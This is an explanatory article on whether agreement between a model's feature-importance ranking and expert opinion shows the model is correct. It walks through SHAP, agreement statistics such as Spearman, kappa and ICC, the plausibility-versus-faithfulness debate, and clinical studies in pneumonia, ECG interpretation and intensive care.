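# Expert Agreement as a Test of Whether a Model Is Correct

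## What does it mean to check a model against expert opinion?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose rules come from data. A training procedure adjusts the program using many past cases with known results until it can predict the result of a new case. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will get worse, and banks use them to decide which payments to stop. Many of these models calculate their predictions using thousands or millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a model made a particular prediction. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that builds tools for describing how a model gets from input to output in terms people can follow.

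A popular way to check what those tools produce is to compare it with what specialists say they would look at. If a model for heart attacks relies mostly on blood pressure and smoking, and cardiologists would too, its developers tend to take the match as a sign that the model is sound. Expert agreement here means how closely a model's output, or its list of important inputs, matches that of human experts. Inter-expert agreement means how closely the experts match one another, and studies report it much less often than one might expect.

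### From features to a ranking

A feature is one input to a model, such as age, blood pressure, a region of an X-ray, or whether a name appears on a watch list. A feature ranking orders the features by importance. People can produce one by scoring each feature. A model's ranking comes from an explanation method, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the output. Explanation methods use different definitions of "contributed", so one model can have several rankings.

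SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Suppose a model predicts that an average child with pneumonia has a 14 percent risk of needing intensive care. Adding only the fact that the child has low blood pressure raises the prediction to 30 percent, adding only heart disease raises it to 20, and adding both raises it to 50. Blood pressure adds 16 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after heart disease, so its SHAP value is the average, 23. Heart disease gets 13 in the same way, and the two values add up to the 36-point rise from 14 to 50. With more features, SHAP averages over every possible order. The number of orders soon becomes too large to compute directly, so the software approximates or uses shortcuts. To rank features for the model as a whole, researchers average the absolute SHAP values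 of each feature over many cases.

To compute permutation importance, a researcher first measures the model's accuracy on cases with known answers. The researcher then shuffles one column of the data, so that each child has some other child's blood pressure, and runs the model again. The drop in accuracy, averaged over a few shuffles to reduce the effect of chance, is that feature's importance. The researcher restores the column and repeats the process for the next one. The method needs the right answers and describes a whole dataset, whereas SHAP needs only the model's outputs and can explain a single case. If two features carry nearly the same information, both can look unimportant, because shuffling one may barely lower accuracy while the other is intact.

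Overlapping features also make SHAP rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data. Two tumor measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the SHAP ranking 48 percent of the time from one training run to another. Each ranking fairly described its own model. But a researcher who trains one model and shows its ranking to a panel of oncologists is showing them only one of several rankings that training could have produced.

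### A typical study: children with pneumonia

A study from Taiwan, *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), shows how the check is usually done. The researchers used records of 8,464 admissions to one hospital between 2010 and 2019 to predict which children would enter intensive care or die within 24 hours. One of these outcomes occurred in 1,166 admissions, or 13.8 percent. They trained three kinds of model on four-fifths of the records and tested them on the rest. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.987, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen child who entered intensive care or died above a randomly chosen child who did neither about 99 percent of the time.

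Three pediatricians specializing in infectious disease, with five, ten and more than twenty years of experience, then scored the importance of each feature on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the three scores and sorted the features by the average to get a single physicians' list. They compared it with the model's list, which they got from SHAP.

The model's top five features were lowest pulse rate, peak body temperature, age, lowest diastolic blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. The physicians' top five were immunodeficiency, lowest oxygen saturation, solid tumors, respiratory disease and cardiovascular disease. The two lists shared only cardiovascular disease. The top ten lists shared two more features, lowest systolic blood pressure and neuropsychological disease. (The abstract attributes the model's list to the random forest, but a sentence in the results attributes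 it to XGBoost, another of the three models.) Liu and colleagues took the overlap as support, writing that it helped them explain the findings "without being accused of using a 'black box'".

Sharing three of the top ten features is weak support. The model drew on up to 41 features, and two lists of ten picked at random from the same 41 would share 2.4 on average, and three or more a little under half the time. The physicians and the model may well have agreed more than their top tens suggest, but that can't be determined from the count alone, and the article doesn't include a correlation between the full lists.

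It also contains no figure for agreement among the three pediatricians. Averaging their scores before the comparison removed that information, because a feature that all three scored 3 has the same average as one they scored 1, 3 and 5.

More recent studies use different methods but don't close that gap. *Temporal Fusion Nexus* (2026), on a model for kidney transplant patients, compares SHAP values with the ratings of a single clinician, so it can't measure agreement between experts. In *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026), the experts didn't make their own ranking but reviewed the model's top 20 features for APDS, a rare inherited immune disorder. They judged 18 of them consistent with the known disease. Another, "tetanus", turned out to come from notes about vaccination rather than infection, a kind of data fault that specialists are good at spotting. The experts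 did not at first associate the last feature, a rattling breath sound called rhonchi, with the disease, but then attributed it to the chest infections these patients often have. *Consistency of XAI Models against Medical Expertise* (Arnaud, Elbattah and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard protocol for such comparisons, with a score for how consistent SHAP explanations are with clinicians' knowledge.

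When researchers do measure agreement among clinicians, it may be about something other than which features matter. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) describes ten clinicians who agreed fairly well when rating how clear and useful different explanation displays were.

Researchers also use this practice outside medicine. Banks screen international payments for sanctions breaches, and *SancScreen* (Jakobs, Kotthaus and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset built from this work. Specialists rated 19 features in each of 753 transactions from −3 (strongly suggests stopping the payment) to +3 (strongly suggests letting it go), with 0 for uninformative. The researchers then measured how far the output of several explanation methods, including SHAP and related methods, lay from these ratings. A version of SHAP that treats a missing feature as a zero was among the closest,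 but it was also among the worst at giving no weight to a feature that the specialists had called irrelevant in 96 percent of cases. How well a method matched the same expert ratings therefore depended on how the researchers made the comparison. Jakobs and colleagues do not report how many specialists took part or how well they agreed with one another.

### Putting a number on agreement

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences between each item's two ranks. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. In the kidney-transplant comparison, the correlation between SHAP's ranking and the clinician's was 0.62 for graft loss, 0.54 for rejection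 and 0.42 for death.

A small invented case shows what such figures can hide. Two experts and a model rank five features, with 1 as the most important.

| Feature | Expert A | Expert B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| W | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 4 |

With five features, the formula reduces to 1 − Σd²/20. The squared differences between the model and expert A add up to 4, so their correlation is 0.8. Those between the model and expert B add up to 2, which gives 0.9. Those between the two experts add up to 8, which gives only 0.6.

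So the model agrees with each expert better than the experts agree with each other. A researcher who had consulted only B would report a correlation of 0.9 and might reasonably be pleased. But if the model had reproduced A's ranking exactly, it would have scored 0.6 against B, and the same researcher would have looked for a fault, even though the model ranked the features just as a qualified expert does. Averaging A's and B's ranks, as Liu and colleagues averaged their pediatricians' scores, raises the model's correlation with the combined list to 0.97 but hides the experts' disagreement. All of these correlations are weak evidence anyway, because two random orderings of only five items correlate at 0.6 or better about one time in six.

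Top-k overlap is a simpler measure that counts how many features two lists share among their first k, ignoring the order within those k and everything below them. It suits people who care only about the leading features, but the result can depend on k. At k = 2, the model's top features in the table are the same as A's, and only one of them is in B's top two, so A looks like the closer match, even though B had the higher Spearman correlation with the model. At k = 3, all three lists contain V, W and X, so the overlap is complete.

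Kappa measures agreement between two people whose judgments fall into categories, such as "relevant" and "irrelevant". Two people who say "relevant" most of the time will often agree by chance, and kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the rate of agreement expected by chance from the observed rate, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from its own literature review. Two reviewers decided separately whether each of 81 papers belonged in the review, and they agreed on 68, or 84 percent. Kappa was 0.625, which implies that they would have agreed on about 57 percent by chance. The first reviewer had found many of the 81 papers hard to place, so the figure probably understates their usual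 agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.71 for the clinicians' ratings of explanation displays, is similar to kappa but works with any number of raters and with numerical scales.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures agreement on numerical scores. Scores vary partly because the items differ and partly because the raters do, and the ICC estimates the share of the variation that comes from the items. An ICC near 1 means that the choice of rater hardly affects an item's score, while an ICC near 0 means that scores depend mostly on the rater or on chance. Several versions exist, and the main choice is whether a consistently generous rater lowers the ICC.

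That choice matters for a five-point scale like the pediatricians'. Suppose one physician scores four features 1, 2, 3, 4 and a colleague scores them 2, 3, 4, 5. Spearman's correlation is 1 because they put the features in the same order, but kappa is −0.23 because they never give the same score. An ICC that counts the colleague's consistently higher scores as disagreement is 0.77, and one that ignores that difference is 1. All four figures are correct, so a report that "the experts agreed" means little unless the reader knows which statistic was used and whether it compares the order of the features or the scores themselves.

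### Three things "correct" can mean

When the statistics are sound and a model's list matches the experts' list well, people say the experts have confirmed that the model is correct. "Correct" can mean at least three things here.

Checking a model can mean testing whether its predictions are right. Researchers do this by comparing them with a reference standard, which is whatever they treat as the right answer. For the pneumonia model, the standard was admission to intensive care, or death, within 24 hours. Doctors decide whom to admit, so a model can score almost perfectly by reproducing one hospital's habits, whether or not those habits are good.

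It can mean that the explanation is faithful, or accurately shows what the model used. A faithful explanation of a bad model will look bad. Nauta and colleagues cite a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A dog expert would reject an explanation that highlights the snow, even though it accurately describes how the classifier works. Researchers can test faithfulness without experts, for instance by removing the features that an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the prediction changes.

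It can also mean that the features matter in the real world, to the outcome itself, regardless of how much weight the model or the experts give them. This importance may be predictive or causal. Peak body temperature ranked second in the pneumonia model, and the children who went to intensive care had a lower median peak than the others (37.6 °C against 38.4 °C). Temperature is therefore useful for predicting who will go to intensive care, but this doesn't show that a fever keeps a child out.

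The largest disagreement in the pneumonia study has at least three possible explanations. The physicians ranked immunodeficiency first and rated solid tumors nearly as high, but both had very little importance in the model. Liu and colleagues suggest that doctors already manage children with these conditions proactively, which makes early transfer less likely. If so, both rankings are right, because the model predicts which children get transferred, while the physicians judged which children are in danger. But SHAP might also have misestimated how much the model relied on these conditions. Or the model might predict badly for these children, and its overall AUC could easily still be high if there were few of them. Comparing the two rankings cannot show which explanation is correct.

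The comparison measures plausibility, meaning how well an explanation fits what people already believe about the task. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues against using plausibility as a criterion at all. It distinguishes a broad sense of the term, in which people judge how reasonable an explanation seems, from a narrow one, in which a formula computes the similarity between the features people marked and those the explanation marked. The rare-disease review measured plausibility in the broad sense, while the pneumonia, kidney and sanctions comparisons all used the narrow one.

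Researchers use plausibility as a proxy for correct predictions, faithful explanations or real-world importance, which are harder to measure directly. A proxy is valid to the extent that it tracks what it stands in for. Reliability is a separate property, measured by kappa and the ICC, that describes how consistently the experts judge the same cases. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is reliable but wrong, and experts can likewise agree closely on a mistaken ranking. If they hardly agree at all, it is unclear what a model's match with any one of them measures.

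### How common the practice is

The fullest count, now a few years old, comes from Nauta and colleagues, who gathered 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method at twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only illustrative examples. Another 58 percent, or 181 papers, included a quantitative evaluation. Drawing on the review, *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reports that 68 of those 181 papers, or 37.6 percent, used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria. It also cites a separate study of 25 people who work with machine learning, 32 percent of whom chose an explanation method by how plausible its output was.

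Not all of the 68 papers involved experts in a strong sense. Many such comparisons use outlines of objects in photographs or highlighted words in a text, which people can supply without professional training. Nauta and colleagues found that 22 percent of the 312 papers included a study with human participants, and 23 percent of those studies, or about sixteen papers, involved specialists in the subject.

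A newer review, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), covers the literature up to January 2025. It found 362 publications that proposed ways of scoring explanations automatically, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Methods in the largest group, with 119 publications, compare an explanation with a known right answer. That answer may come from human annotators or from an artificial dataset built so that the important features are known, and the total of 119 does not separate the two. Methods in the second-largest group, with 75 publications, change the inputs that an explanation singles out and measure the effect on the prediction. *Unifying VXAI* counted original proposals rather than everyday use, and left out evaluation by human raters. Its figures therefore cannot show whether reliance on expert opinion has grown or shrunk since 2020.

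A self-explanation is a large language model's description, in words, of why it gave an answer. Researchers still generally measure how plausible a self-explanation is by comparing it with a human explanation and counting a closer match as better. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticizes these evaluations for ignoring how much the human judges know about the subject and how people's explanations vary.

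## What would a match between the two rankings show?

A study like the one on children with pneumonia compares the experts' ranking of features with the ranking that an explanation method drew from the model. People then draw conclusions about two other rankings that nobody can observe directly, which are how important each feature is inside the model and how important it is to the outcome. When a developer says that doctors "confirmed" a model, the doctors have not seen either of these two rankings.

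Getting from the comparison to the conclusion takes two assumptions. The explanation method has to report what the model uses, and the experts have to be right about what matters. If both assumptions hold, a match does mean that the model relies on features that matter. If either fails, the lists can agree or disagree for other reasons. (Experts may also list features that they don't rely on in practice, but comparing lists can't reveal that.)

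An unfaithful explanation can produce a match by itself. Suppose a model recognizes pneumonia by a mark that one hospital's X-ray machine leaves in the corner of the image, while the explanation method tends to highlight large, central objects, which in a chest X-ray are the lungs. Radiologists would approve of the explanation, but the model would fail at a hospital whose machine doesn't leave the mark. The experts and the model can also share a mistake. If doctors have overrated a symptom and the model learned from their diagnoses, it will overrate the symptom too, and the rankings will match.

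A model can also use the right features in the wrong way. Many rankings order features by the size of their effect and leave out its direction, so a model that treated low oxygen as a good sign could have the same ranking as one that treated it as a danger. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 19 said they also look at direction. One recalled that bankruptcy counted toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

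Mismatches are just as ambiguous. The model may be at fault, the experts may have missed something, or the model may use a stand-in for the feature they named. The model and the experts may also be answering different questions, as perhaps happened in the pneumonia study. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, adds that an explanation can look unreasonable because of a fault in either the model or the explanation method. Nauta and colleagues point out that both faults look the same from outside, so examining the explanation more closely doesn't reveal which one is responsible.

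### How far a match should move the odds

A match with the experts' ranking is stronger evidence that a model is sound if unsound models rarely match. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much stronger. Suppose that 70 of 100 models rely on sound features and 30 don't, so a model picked at random has a 0.7 chance of being sound. If 80 percent of the sound models match the experts, that makes 56. If half of the unsound ones also match, that adds 15, and a model that matches has a 56/71, or 0.79, chance of being sound. If only a tenth of the unsound ones match, that adds 3, and the chance rises to 56/59, or 0.95.

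| | Half of unsound models match | A tenth of unsound models match |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being sound after a match | 56/71 = 0.79 | 56/59 = 0.95 |
| Chance of being sound after a mismatch | 14/29 = 0.48 | 14/41 = 0.34 |

Sound models match equally often in both columns, so the whole difference comes from how often unsound models match, which comparisons like the pneumonia study don't estimate. A rate of one half is plausible. In that study, a random ranking would have passed almost half the time if three shared features in the top ten counted as a match. A developer who tries several explanation methods and keeps the one that experts like best raises the rate further. In the extreme case, every model matches, sound or not, and a match leaves the probability at 0.7.

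With the one-half figure, a mismatch lowers the probability that the model is correct by 22 points, while a match raises it by only 9. After a mismatch, the odds are still roughly even, which is reason to investigate the model but hardly to discard it.

### Human explanations as an answer key

The calculation assumes that the ranking attributed to the model reflects how the model works. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about programs that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers too often take this for granted because they conflate plausibility with faithfulness. They want human judgment kept out of faithfulness tests. They argue that nobody can tell from an explanation whether it describes the model, because anyone who understood the model that well wouldn't need the explanation. Feature lists written by people don't solve the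 problem, because they describe what the model should have used. A faithful explanation of a bad model, such as the one that relied on snow, would score poorly against them.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a second program, trained on human-written explanations, writes the explanations for the model. These will sound sensible whatever the model did. If a judge reads an explanation next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning, a sensible explanation could do more damage than a clumsy one.

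Comparing a model's explanation with what people know about the task gives only indirect evidence of the model's inner workings. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes a related argument that the comparison gives no useful information about them, because what people know doesn't depend on the model. This goes a little too far. An accurate model and a well-informed doctor both track the same disease, so we would expect their lists to overlap more than chance, and it would be at least odd if the lists had nothing in common. The evidence is weakest for models that reach the answer in unusual ways.

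*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, by Weina Jin, Xiaoxiao Li and Ghassan Hamarneh, takes the argument furthest. They say an explanation is correct when it matches the model's own decision process. A doctor's reasoning may differ from that process, so it can't serve as the ground truth. People want explanations largely to find a model's errors and shortcuts. If researchers reward an explanation method for resembling human reasoning, they encourage explanations that leave these out.

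Jin, Li and Hamarneh call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a "misleading explanation". They illustrate the danger with a model that is right 90 percent of the time. Suppose its developers choose the most plausible explanation method available, and doctors accept the model's answer in an additional 5 percent of cases as a result. That is 50 more acceptances in every 1,000 cases. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, 45 of those answers will be right and 5 wrong. Patients are worse off only if the doctors would have got more than 45 of the 50 right unaided.

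In part of one study, 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumors on 25 MRI scans. After grading a scan, they saw the model's grade with a heatmap (an overlay marking the regions that supposedly mattered) and gave a final answer. They also scored from 0 to 10 how well each heatmap matched their clinical judgment. The average score was 6.5 for the 649 decisions that ended in agreement with the model and 3.8 for the 95 that ended in disagreement. Plausible heatmaps may have persuaded surgeons to agree, but surgeons who already agreed with the model also had reason to like its heatmap. The study could not separate surgeons who accepted the model's answer from those who reached the same answer alone.

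In a second analysis, they applied 16 explanation methods to brain-tumor models that were right about 89 percent of the time. They measured plausibility as the share of the highlighting that fell inside the tumor. The methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. This was partly unavoidable, because a method that highlights the tumor on every scan will also highlight it on scans the model gets wrong. Even so, a developer who picked a method for its plausibility would have tended to pick a misleading one.

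An earlier version of the paper stopped at not recommending plausibility as a criterion. The 2025 version says that researchers "should stop using plausibility" to evaluate or optimize explanation methods. (It also lowers the count of papers that used plausibility from 68 to 62.)

That conclusion is about explanation methods, and it still leaves room for checking models. Jin, Li and Hamarneh compare an explanation method to a telescope, which is separate from what it is pointed at. If two methods explain the same model and one comes closer to the experts, the difference lies in the methods, but if one method explains two models and one model comes closer, the difference may well lie in the models. Jin, Li and Hamarneh also accept that training a model to use features people consider important can improve it. So a match can count in a model's favor, provided someone has first tested the explanation's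 faithfulness in another way.

Dembinsky and colleagues disagree with rejecting plausibility entirely. They keep it on their list of desirable properties because, they argue, people more easily accept and interpret explanations that fit their expectations. But when one prediction in ten is wrong, it is doubtful that easier acceptance is a benefit. Jin, Li and Hamarneh grant that plausible features make an explanation easier to understand, though they think a caption describing an unfamiliar feature can also do this.

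### Plausibility as an alarm

Experts might still use plausibility to catch errors. If the model's reasons for a prediction look absurd, they can distrust that prediction without knowing how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg agree that how convincing an explanation looks can help users judge whether a model is right, but they invented a case to show that this has little to do with faithfulness. A system highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model at the right times and perform better. Yet none of the highlights accurately describe what the model did. The method only requires that explanations look more convincing when the prediction is right.

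Jin, Li and Hamarneh worked out how strong that link has to be. In their simplified setting, a doctor either accepts the model's answer or sticks with a judgment formed without it. Let h be the doctor's accuracy alone and m the model's, and let the doctor accept a fraction a of the model's right answers and a fraction b of its wrong ones. If the doctor's errors are unrelated to the model's, the accuracy of the pair is

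h + m(1 − h)a − h(1 − m)b.

The second term is the share of cases in which the doctor would have been wrong but accepted the model's right answer. The third is the share in which the doctor would have been right but accepted a wrong one. If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, a equals b and the formula becomes a weighted average of h and m, so the pair cannot beat the better of the two. Suppose the doctor is right 80 percent of the time and the model 90 percent. If the doctor accepts 90 percent of the model's answers, whether right or wrong, the pair scores 89 percent, and the hospital would do better to use the model alone. If the doctor accepts 90 percent of the right answers but only half of the wrong ones, the pair scores 92.2 percent.

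The same three researchers had already tested whether real heatmaps allow that kind of discrimination. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) trained models to grade brain tumors from MRI scans and produced heatmaps with 16 methods. The models' accuracy averaged 88 percent. Each patient had four types of scan, which show different things about the same tissue. They scored each heatmap by how much of its highlighting fell inside the tumor, giving more weight to the scans on which the tumor mattered more to the model's predictions. They then compared the scores for right and wrong predictions.

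The difference was statistically significant for 12 of the 16 methods, so the scores carry some information. But the two sets of scores overlapped, and Jin and colleagues concluded that a doctor may not be able to rely on a heatmap to spot an error. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* also reports results that suggest a weak link. One evaluation of 16 methods on brain tumors found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decision, and another, covering two medical imaging tasks, found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions. A weak warning sign can still be useful if checking it takes little effort. To find out whether this one is useful, the formula requires measuring how often doctors accept right and wrong answers when they see the heatmaps.

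These scores also came from a computer that was given the tumor's outline, and doctors judging by eye may do worse. Six neurosurgeons, five of them still in training, rated a small set of the heatmaps, and their ratings barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16). Jin and colleagues also noticed that doctors tended to assume a heatmap was a completely faithful picture of the model's reasoning, and accepted or rejected the model's advice on that basis.

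The same evaluation includes a test where the researchers knew what the model was using. They generated artificial scans in which a tumor's shape, round or irregular, indicated its grade. The shape always matched the true grade on one type of scan, T1C, and matched it 70 percent of the time on another, FLAIR. When the researchers made the two types of scan contradict each other, the trained model's predictions followed the T1C shape practically every time. The model did not use the FLAIR shape because the T1C shape was a better predictor. An expert who called the FLAIR shape important would have been right that it helped predict grade in the artificial scans, but wrong about what the model used.

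None of the 16 methods was good at pointing to what this model used. The best averaged 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and SmoothGrad, whose heatmaps of real scans the neurosurgeons had rated highest, averaged 0.03. SmoothGrad did comparatively well on a different faithfulness test, in which the researchers removed parts of real scans in the heatmap's order of importance and measured how fast the model's accuracy fell. So the two faithfulness tests don't fully agree with each other either, but neither gives much reason to trust SmoothGrad because the surgeons rated it highest.

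### More than one right ranking

Even a faithful method and a well-informed expert might disagree, because there may be no single right ranking for them to agree on.

Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then applied six methods to a small neural network that used seven features to sort criminal defendants into high and low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, their rankings of the features correlated negatively for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, two methods that divide a picture into patches agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two that score single pixels had a correlation of almost zero.

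Krishna and colleagues also showed machine learning practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favorite method, or didn't know what to do. A panel of doctors who approve a list presented as the model's may therefore be approving the output of whichever explanation method the developer preferred.

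In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) found much the same with five explanation methods and two language models. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.43 for the simpler model and 0.11 for the more complex one. A tau of 0.11 means two rankings agree on the order of about 55 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

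Neely and colleagues think the five methods should not be expected to agree, so disagreement need not mean that at most one of them is any good. A ranking compresses a complicated model into a single list, and several compressions may be equally faithful. Many rankings may also be plausible. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, even professional annotators would struggle to say which is more important. *From Plausible to Actionable* similarly advises evaluators of language models' self-explanations not to treat one reference explanation as the standard when several are valid.

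Overlapping features make the problem worse, and *ECG Feature Importance Rankings* (Mehari, Sundar and colleagues, 2024) shows by how much. The paper compared the results of 20 ways of ranking features with the features that cardiologists use to diagnose three conditions from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It started from 117 measurements that a cardiologist would typically consider. For one of the conditions, left bundle branch block, in which the signal reaches the left side of the heart late, a textbook's diagnostic rules use 14 of the measurements. All 14 describe the QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears when the heart's main chambers activate.

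The researchers scored each ranking by its top five features, with five points for first place, four for second, and so on. Only features on the cardiologists' list earned points, and the researchers rescaled the total to 100. A random forest's features, ranked by SHAP, scored 33, which is what a ranking gets if its first feature is on the list and the next four are not. When features that correlated strongly with one on the list also earned points, the score rose to 94. Much of the improvement across methods came from the shape of the T wave, the later bump that appears as the chambers recover, because it is closely correlated with the duration of the QRS complex. Counting correlated features makes the test easier because it expands the list from 14 features to 42, which raises the expected score of a random ranking from about 12 to about 36. A score of 94 is still far above chance, but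 whether the model "agreed with cardiologists" depended mostly on whether correlated features counted.

Models with the same accuracy also ranked the features differently. A random forest, boosted trees, logistic regression and a neural network all classified every test record for this condition correctly. When their features were ranked by SHAP and stand-ins were counted, they scored 94, 93, 75 and 71 respectively. SHAP's approximations may account for part of the gap, but there are many ways to separate these records, and training doesn't require a model to use the cardiologists' way. Jacovi and Goldberg note in their review that some tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, which these results give reason to doubt.

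A model's ranking can also change with the task. Mehari and colleagues used their models only to distinguish each condition from a healthy heart. In a companion study, models also had to distinguish the three conditions from one another. The five features that most often reached the top for left bundle branch block were entirely different, although the textbook rules were the same. The researchers had also prepared the data differently, so the new task may not explain all of the change.

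### Where the right answers came from

What a match shows depends on what the model learned to predict. The target may be an outcome that happens whatever experts think, such as the loss of a transplanted kidney, or an expert's judgment, such as a cardiologist's reading of an ECG. Many targets, such as admission to intensive care, combine the two. In Krishna and colleagues' data, a commercial risk program rather than a person labeled defendants as high or low risk, so a model trained on those labels learns to imitate another program.

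When the target is an outcome, the experts' list comes from their training and their patients, and the model's list comes from records of what happened. These sources are partly separate, so a match is some evidence that both lists are right. When experts made the target, the model learned from their judgments and very likely picked up the features they use. If they rely on a worthless feature, the model will tend to rely on it too. In the Bayesian example, this raises the share of unsound models that match, so a match is only weak evidence about the disease. It is still some evidence that the model has learned to imitate the experts in the expected way, which may be all that a hospital wants from a program that reads ECGs.

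Mehari and colleagues treated the cardiologists' features as the gold standard for judging the 20 ranking methods. But cardiologists had also labelled the records, presumably using much the same rules. If a cardiologist writes "left bundle branch block" whenever the QRS complex is wide, QRS width will predict the label whatever it means for the patient. The comparison would therefore be circular as evidence that the rules are right about hearts. It makes more sense as a test of the ranking methods, because the researchers knew roughly which rule had produced the labels and could see which methods recovered it.

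The simplest of the three conditions, first-degree atrioventricular block, has a single rule: the PR interval, the time the signal takes to get from the upper chambers to the lower ones, exceeds 200 milliseconds. All 20 methods ranked the PR interval first. But the labels didn't always fit the rule when the researchers used software to measure the interval. It was 200 milliseconds or less in 236 of the 796 records labeled with the condition, and more than 200 in 23 of the 796 healthy ones. The software and the cardiologists had probably measured the same traces differently.

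Left bundle branch block makes a poorer test. The researchers also measured how well each feature alone separated patients from healthy people. The two worst of the 117 features did no better than chance, and both were on the cardiologists' list of 14. The Gaussian process, which scored best on the strict version of the test, got 27 of its 60 points for ranking one of these two features second. That ranking may be reasonable, since a feature that is useless alone can help in combination with others. Some of the textbook rule's meaning may also have been lost, because the rule is partly about whether the spike has a notch and the researchers had to translate it into peak heights. That ranking counted in the method's favor on one of the study's checks and against it on another.

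The rankings and the textbook rules for left bundle branch block differ on the T wave, but both may be right. The wave's shape in one standard view of the heart reached the top five in 12 of the 20 rankings, although the rules don't mention it. In that view, 99 percent of the healthy records had a normal upright T wave, while 96 percent of the patients' records had one that was fully or partly inverted, so the feature is clearly informative in these data. But Mehari and colleagues point out that textbooks may give conditions that are sufficient for a diagnosis without listing every change that comes with the disease, so a cardiologist who leaves the T wave off the list hasn't necessarily overlooked it.

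A different textbook might also have changed the scores. The researchers took their rules from one German ECG course because it was simple and clear. They note that other sources often give slightly different conditions for the same diagnosis.

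## How much do experts disagree, and over what?

Doctors disagree even when they look at the same few numbers about the same patient, and their textbooks differ too. How much doctors disagree depends on the task, the answers they can choose from and the statistic used to measure disagreement. Three studies, in intensive care, general medicine and psychiatry, are detailed enough to show where the differences come from.

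### Eleven consultants and sixty patients

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) examines the grades that 11 consultants (senior specialists) at a Glasgow hospital gave to the same 60 intensive-care records. Each record was an hourly snapshot of six features: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, which support a failing circulation, the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing, the oxygen level in the blood, the average blood pressure and the heart rate. The consultants graded each patient from A, relatively stable, to E, severe cardiovascular instability. Intensive-care doctors use these features regularly, and the researchers chose a simple task to keep inconsistency low, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.383. One consultant gave grade C to 2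 of the 60 patients, and another gave it to 22.

The researchers then trained a separate random forest on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half the records came from patients who left intensive care alive within the next hour, and half from patients who died in that time. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed less about the patients who left alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who died (0.267), though the second figure is unreliable because the consultants had rarely used grade E. Each model also had only 60 examples from which to learn five grades, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the training rather than the consultants.

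The importance of the six features varied from model to model. For an A grade, the model trained on one consultant's grades relied most on noradrenaline, another consultant's model relied most on oxygen concentration, and a third's relied on both about equally. The third model was also the least likely to classify a patient as ready to leave, while the other two were the most likely. Sylolypavan and colleagues take this as a sign that the consultants reason differently. They may well be right, but they inferred the reasoning from the grades, and feature rankings can shift when a researcher retrains a model on so little data.

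One way to settle such disputes is to defer to the most senior person. Sylolypavan and colleagues wanted to test whether such a "super expert" exists, but the grades were anonymous, so they couldn't tell who was senior. Instead, they checked whether the models that best reproduced their own consultant's grades also did best in Bern. The correlation was 0.51, which they considered too weak to support the idea, though with only 11 consultants, a correlation of that size is weak evidence either way. When they repeated the test with five hours of data per patient, the correlation was 0.64 or −0.51, depending on how they converted grades into outcomes, which leaves open whether seniority helps.

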